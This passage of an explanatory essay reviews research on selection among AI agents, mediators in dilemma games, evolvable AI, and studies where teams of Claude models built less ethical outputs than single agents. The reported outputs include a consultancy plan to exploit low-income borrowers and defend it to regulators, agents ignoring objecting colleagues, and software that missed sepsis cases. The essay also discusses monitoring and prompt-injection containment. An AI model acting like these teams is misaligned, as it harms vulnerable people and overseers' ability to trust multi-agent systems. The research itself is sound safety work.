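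This tenfold reduction depends on the monitor's mistakes being independent from round to round. If the monitor repeatedly flags the same honest agent, for example because of its writing style, the warning gives that agent very little protection. Agents must also keep the same identity, or a free rider could return under a new name after each warning. The record must also go back far enough to catch an agent that free-rides only in alternate rounds. Such an agent gains an average of 6 points per round, but the monitor flags it twice in a row only 9% of the time, so its fines average 1.35 points.

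Ng and Shen tested an automatic regulator with longer records, which tracked each agent over five rounds. It moved offenders from a warning through fines of 2, 4 and 6 units to a three-round suspension, and two clean rounds moved an agent back down. In the first 50 rounds, honest agents gained 318 units with or without the regulator. In the last 50, when almost half of the participants were programs that always cheated, honest agents gained 319 units with it and 283 without it. This is only one run, but it is consistent with the idea that graduated sanctions do little harm while agents behave well. The regulator could also penalise agents for completing too few trades, so it might punish an honest agent that had found no trustworthy partner.

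*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) proposes grading punishment by how serious the defection is rather than by how often the agent has offended.

### When selection favours cooperation

The best condition in Ng and Shen's experiment, at 1,556 units, let agents hand a trade to a neutral program that delivered both sides' goods, so neither could cheat. This condition used no punishment. Tewolde and colleagues tested a more general form of this program, called a mediator, on six language models playing four dilemmas.

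In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 points if the other player delegates and 1 if the other defects. Defecting without the mediator earns 1 point in either case. A purely selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating.

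The researchers then simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. In the table, 0% means players earn as much as if everyone defected, and 100% means they earn as much as if everyone cooperated.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single games, no mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
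| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection made already poor outcomes slightly worse when the rules rewarded defection, but removed nearly all the remaining defection when the rules rewarded cooperation. In Willis and colleagues' study, users also copied whatever earned more, but they were in large anonymous groups with none of these mechanisms. Reputation was less successful than the mechanisms in the table. When agents changed partners every round and could see each new partner's past behaviour, they achieved only 23% to 32% of the possible gain, and seeing more of the history made them slightly less cooperative.

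These games had only two or three players. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates would be much less useful in a group of 64, where a single refusal would end cooperation.

### Do deployed agents form evolving populations?

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that copies inherit the differences, and that some variants leave more copies than others. The simulations are designed to meet these conditions. How fully real deployments meet them depends on what is copied.

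Copies of a released model normally have identical weights and don't pass on anything they learn in use, so there is no inherited variation among them for selection to act on. Different models vary, and users choose some far more than others, but a company usually trains the next version deliberately rather than releasing random variants and keeping the best. Prompts, tools and stored memories fit the conditions for natural selection more closely, since people modify them, share the ones that work and abandon the rest.

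Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) that AI capable of evolving could bring about a new major transition in evolution, and they propose keeping its replication under central human control. This proposal targets the condition of unequal copying. If every copy needs approval, a variant can't spread just because it is good at getting itself copied.

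Selection continues even when copying is controlled, because whoever approves the copies is also selecting. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a central program made every copy. Accuracy still fell to 10%, because the program based its choices on profit, which depended only on tokens. Checking each new prompt on a few questions before admitting it could have prevented this. Controlling copying would therefore be most useful if whoever approves the copies tested how each variant affects the whole system, including traits that aren't rewarded.

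The proposal is also easier to apply to weights that a company keeps on its own servers than to weights it has published, because the company can't control copies of the published ones. Prompts are even harder to control. Users in Willis and colleagues' simulation inherited only the choice of a model and an attitude, which one person can pass to another in a sentence.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*, whose subtitle describes evolvable AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat". He and Simon Friederich had made a fuller case in *The selfish machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that people do the selecting, and do it with foresight. Like animal breeders, people can choose docile and obedient variants, so selection needn't favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich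 agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

This seems right about most AI today, since people or their programs make nearly all the decisions about copying. But domestication describes who does the selecting and doesn't guarantee good results. The commercial hens that did so badly in shared cages were domesticated. Human users also make all the copying decisions in Willis and colleagues' simulation. Each chooses sensibly on the available evidence, but the public goods game in groups of 64 still ends with 4% of the possible welfare. A breeder can select for docility only if they notice it and have a reason to care, and a user whose selfish agent harms mainly strangers may neither notice the selfishness nor have a reason to care about it.

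Müller and colleagues responded that the threat is "too grave to be left to intuition". The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because both see uncontrolled replication as the main danger, and "not yet" allows that it could still happen. They disagree about how far we can rely on present human control. The simulations support a narrower worry than either side's, which is that selection can produce bad results even while humans control every copy.

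In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey, one of the biologists behind the bacterial mat experiments, and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that selection would act on the combination as a unit, as it does on a cell and its mitochondria.

For natural selection to act on human–AI combinations, they would have to differ from each other, reproduce as combinations, and pass their differences on. The first condition is already plausible, as people use different systems in different ways, and some may prosper as a result. The other two are mostly missing. Children don't inherit their parents' AI assistants in the way they inherit mitochondria, and a company can replace the model behind millions of assistants in a day. AI systems spread almost entirely by horizontal transmission, as symbionts do when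 they pass between hosts rather than from parent to offspring. A system can therefore succeed by appealing to new users, whether or not it helps its present users have or raise children. Organisations are a closer fit, because a firm can found a branch that copies both its staff's working practices and its AI systems. But the company that supplies the AI usually sells it to the firm's rivals too, so the supplier's success doesn't depend on any one firm surviving.

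## Teams built from individually aligned models

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, populations of agents did badly because users copied whatever earned more. A team of language models can also do harm when nobody trains, copies or removes its members, even if each member would have behaved well alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared such teams with single agents running on the same model.

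### Consultants and programmers

The researchers built two kinds of team. One was a consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The consultancy worked on ten requests from fictional clients, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one request, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities who kept extending their loans.

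In the software team, a project manager divided a job among coders, who approved each other's work. One job was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

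Seven language models scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale came from the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, so it measures how well a proposal meets Anthropic's own standard. The researchers scored the software without judges, by running each program on new data and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

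They ran each consulting request 15 times and each software job 50 times. To make the comparison fairer, they told the single consultant to imagine a discussion among members of a consultancy and gave the single coder more iterations.

### How large the gap was

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average served the client better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. On the bank's request, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to Shen and colleagues' post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, selling them loans designed around repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

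Across the ten requests, the ethics gap averaged 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals averaged 6.86, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. To check whether the judges were just rewarding cautious language, the researchers asked people to rate what 74 of the proposals would do if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethics specialists, but the difference is large.

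The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the gap doesn't show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. The sepsis score is also one-sided, because a program that treats everybody gets full marks for ethics. Single agents running on the newer Claude Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that did roughly that. Some teams found a compromise that a hospital might reasonably prefer.

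### Newer models and different teams

The table compares the two models. Each figure is the team's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

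Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams on two kinds of task. On news recommendations, its single agents and teams were both more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send their emails in the right format.

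How the team was organised mattered much less. It had only a slight effect on ethics across 90 sampled consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat, some arranged around a hub and some connected at random. In the software tasks, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, and teams of two, four or eight scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that better models might solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested this on five Claude models, with one project manager and eight coders per team. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than a single agent. The safety scores are the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

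| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaves on a different task.

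*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports that interactions between models can also magnify, create or reverse biases, depending on the size of the group.

### Why teams do worse

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main patterns, though they didn't isolate either one experimentally. The first is that narrow tasks hide the purpose of the work. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to search the web or project revenues mostly just did so. In one software run, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles by

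priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

with the highest priority first. This would make sense in a program that picks articles for fact-checkers, so it was probably a misunderstanding. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent.

The other pattern is that agents' concerns fail to stop an unethical plan. Some consultants objected by email, and colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later messages. Others, trying to be helpful, added caveats to a colleague's unethical plan. This suggests that pressure to meet the team's goal also plays a part. When the researchers explicitly told agents to ignore ethics, the consulting gap widened for Opus 4.1, partly because single agents refused more often. But that test applied deliberate pressure, so it doesn't show how much pressure contributes when the instructions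 are neutral.

Discussion itself may also change moral judgement. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models discussing moral dilemmas in groups became more willing to accept harm for a better overall result. This might apply to the consultants, but it can't explain the gap in the follow-up's software teams, where the coders couldn't message each other.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a fifth explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, the problem was that the team's two targets conflicted. The team was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so for 100 patients the budget covered only 14 treatments, and 28 of the patients had sepsis. Any program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of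 them, which an agent could discover by running the finished program on the training data.

For each run, a language model annotated whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three behaviours were less common in teams than with a single agent, even though a team had nine agents that could have run the test. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced this difference to 3.9 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. On news recommendations, they account for only 16% of the difference.

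The 84% is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers didn't control which teams tested or fixed their programs, so something else could have caused both the fixing and the better scores. The annotating model also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

Their experiments with changes to the team are stronger evidence because the changes were assigned at random. One change was to make a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any part of it. Another was to have the project manager write a document of safety requirements and share it with everyone. The table shows the average gain in safety over an unchanged team, in percentage points.

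| Change | Sepsis treatment | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document addressed narrow tasks by telling every coder what the program had to achieve, and the group chat addressed lost messages. Both helped, but unevenly, and neither closed the gap reliably, so neither problem explains all of it. On the sepsis task, the chat improved results by 54 points with Mythos Preview but didn't improve them with Opus 4.6. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, as one would expect if shared responsibility is the problem.

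In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar result mathematically, though they use "responsibility" in a different sense. They show that if several parties decide in turn and each has a meaningful say, more than one of them must be responsible for some outcomes.

For sepsis treatment, diffusion of responsibility is probably the main cause. The news gap is still largely unexplained, and the best combination of changes closed only about two thirds of it.

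### Aligned with the team or with people

Multilevel selection doesn't predict these results. The agents were frozen, like Kimi K2.5's subagents, and nobody chose which ones to copy, so there was no selection among them. The teams were close to ideal by the theory's standards, because the members were copies of one model, produced a single joint result, and had no individual scores to raise at the others' expense. Ignoring a fault wasn't defection, since the agent gained nothing by it. Flaws shared by identical copies can't explain the gap either, because a single copy of the same model did better.

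Interaction between fixed agents can be enough to cause the failure. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example with two agents. The first sends messages but never runs a program, and the second does nothing when it is alone. Each is safe alone, but a message from the first can lead the second to run a dangerous program. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from real incidents that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their members.

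The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the commercial hens that breeders selected in single cages. Developers likewise train and test Claude's ethical behaviour mostly in conversations with one user, so Claude may not have learned to act as a good colleague would.

The parts of a team can be aligned with the whole, meaning that they advance its goal. The whole can also be aligned with people, meaning that its actions are good for those it affects. In the consultancy, the agents were often aligned with the team but not with people, as they worked together well on a plan to exploit borrowers. The software teams are a less clear case because safety was one of their stated goals, so a team that missed most sepsis cases failed at one of its own goals as well as failing the patients.

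In a sample of 90 consultancies, Shen and colleagues instructed some of the agents to ignore ethics, then looked for teams that no other team beat on both business and ethics. In every such team, either all the agents had these instructions or none did. Agreement among the members made a team effective at whatever they agreed on.

Policing and shared fate could therefore make a team more harmful. Suppose some agents object to harmful proposals, and this lowers the client's rating of the team. One team of ten has eight objectors and another has two. Each member scores 10 minus 5 times the share of objectors in its team, so members of the first team score 6 and members of the second score 9. If a developer copies each agent as many times as its score, the first team produces 60 copies, including 48 objectors, and the second produces 90, including 18 objectors. The share of objectors across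 both teams falls from 50% to 44%.

If the teams also police objectors by taking 2 points from each for holding up the work, objectors' share falls to 35%. Under shared fate, where the developer copies only the better-rated team, it falls to 20%. Shared fate selects about as strongly here as it did for cooperators in the first section's example, but here it favours agents that stay silent. If the rating counted harm to outsiders, objectors would raise their team's rating, and the same measures could favour them.

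This is an old result about punishment in general. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can make a costly behavior stable whether or not it benefits the group. The consultants who stopped emailing objectors were already doing something like policing, although nobody had told them to.

### The case for limited, separate components

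Some researchers think dividing a system into parts makes it safer. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information and permissions. For example, no single agent in an office assistant should have all the permissions needed to read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company. If different agents hold those permissions, a malicious web page can't simply instruct the agent that reads it to send out private files.

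They also argue that such systems are easier to inspect. A developer can check a narrow agent against a short list of what it may receive, use and produce. The developer can also keep messages between agents in readable language, whereas a large model's internal workings are hard to translate into human concepts. When something goes wrong, the developer is more likely to find the component responsible and replace it.

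The experiments with teams support part of this argument. Because the agents communicated by email, Shen and colleagues could see where an objection disappeared. But inspecting each component separately would have missed much of the problem, since an agent that accurately projected a bank's revenue had done its job. Hyland and colleagues accept that checking individual agents isn't enough, and they list as an open problem how to tell whether a task has been divided safely.

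They could fairly reply that these teams weren't the systems they have in mind. The agents had narrow assignments but were general-purpose models, with few limits on what they could do. Stricter limits would help contain an agent that tried to exceed its role. But those limits probably wouldn't help the bank's customers, because writing a harmful proposal requires no special access, and an agent that can only project revenue can't recognise predatory lending.

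The remedy that worked best, a safety lead who could see the whole program and change any of it, fits awkwardly with Hyland and colleagues' proposal. They warn that a coordinator with unrestricted information and authority could recreate the dangers of a single large model, and would rather separate the power to propose from the power to approve. Srinivasan and colleagues tried something close to this by having the project manager, who could read and run the code but not edit it, approve each coder's work with the safety of the whole system in mind. This didn't reliably close the gap. An overseer running on a different model, with the power to block the finished program, might do better, but they didn't test one.
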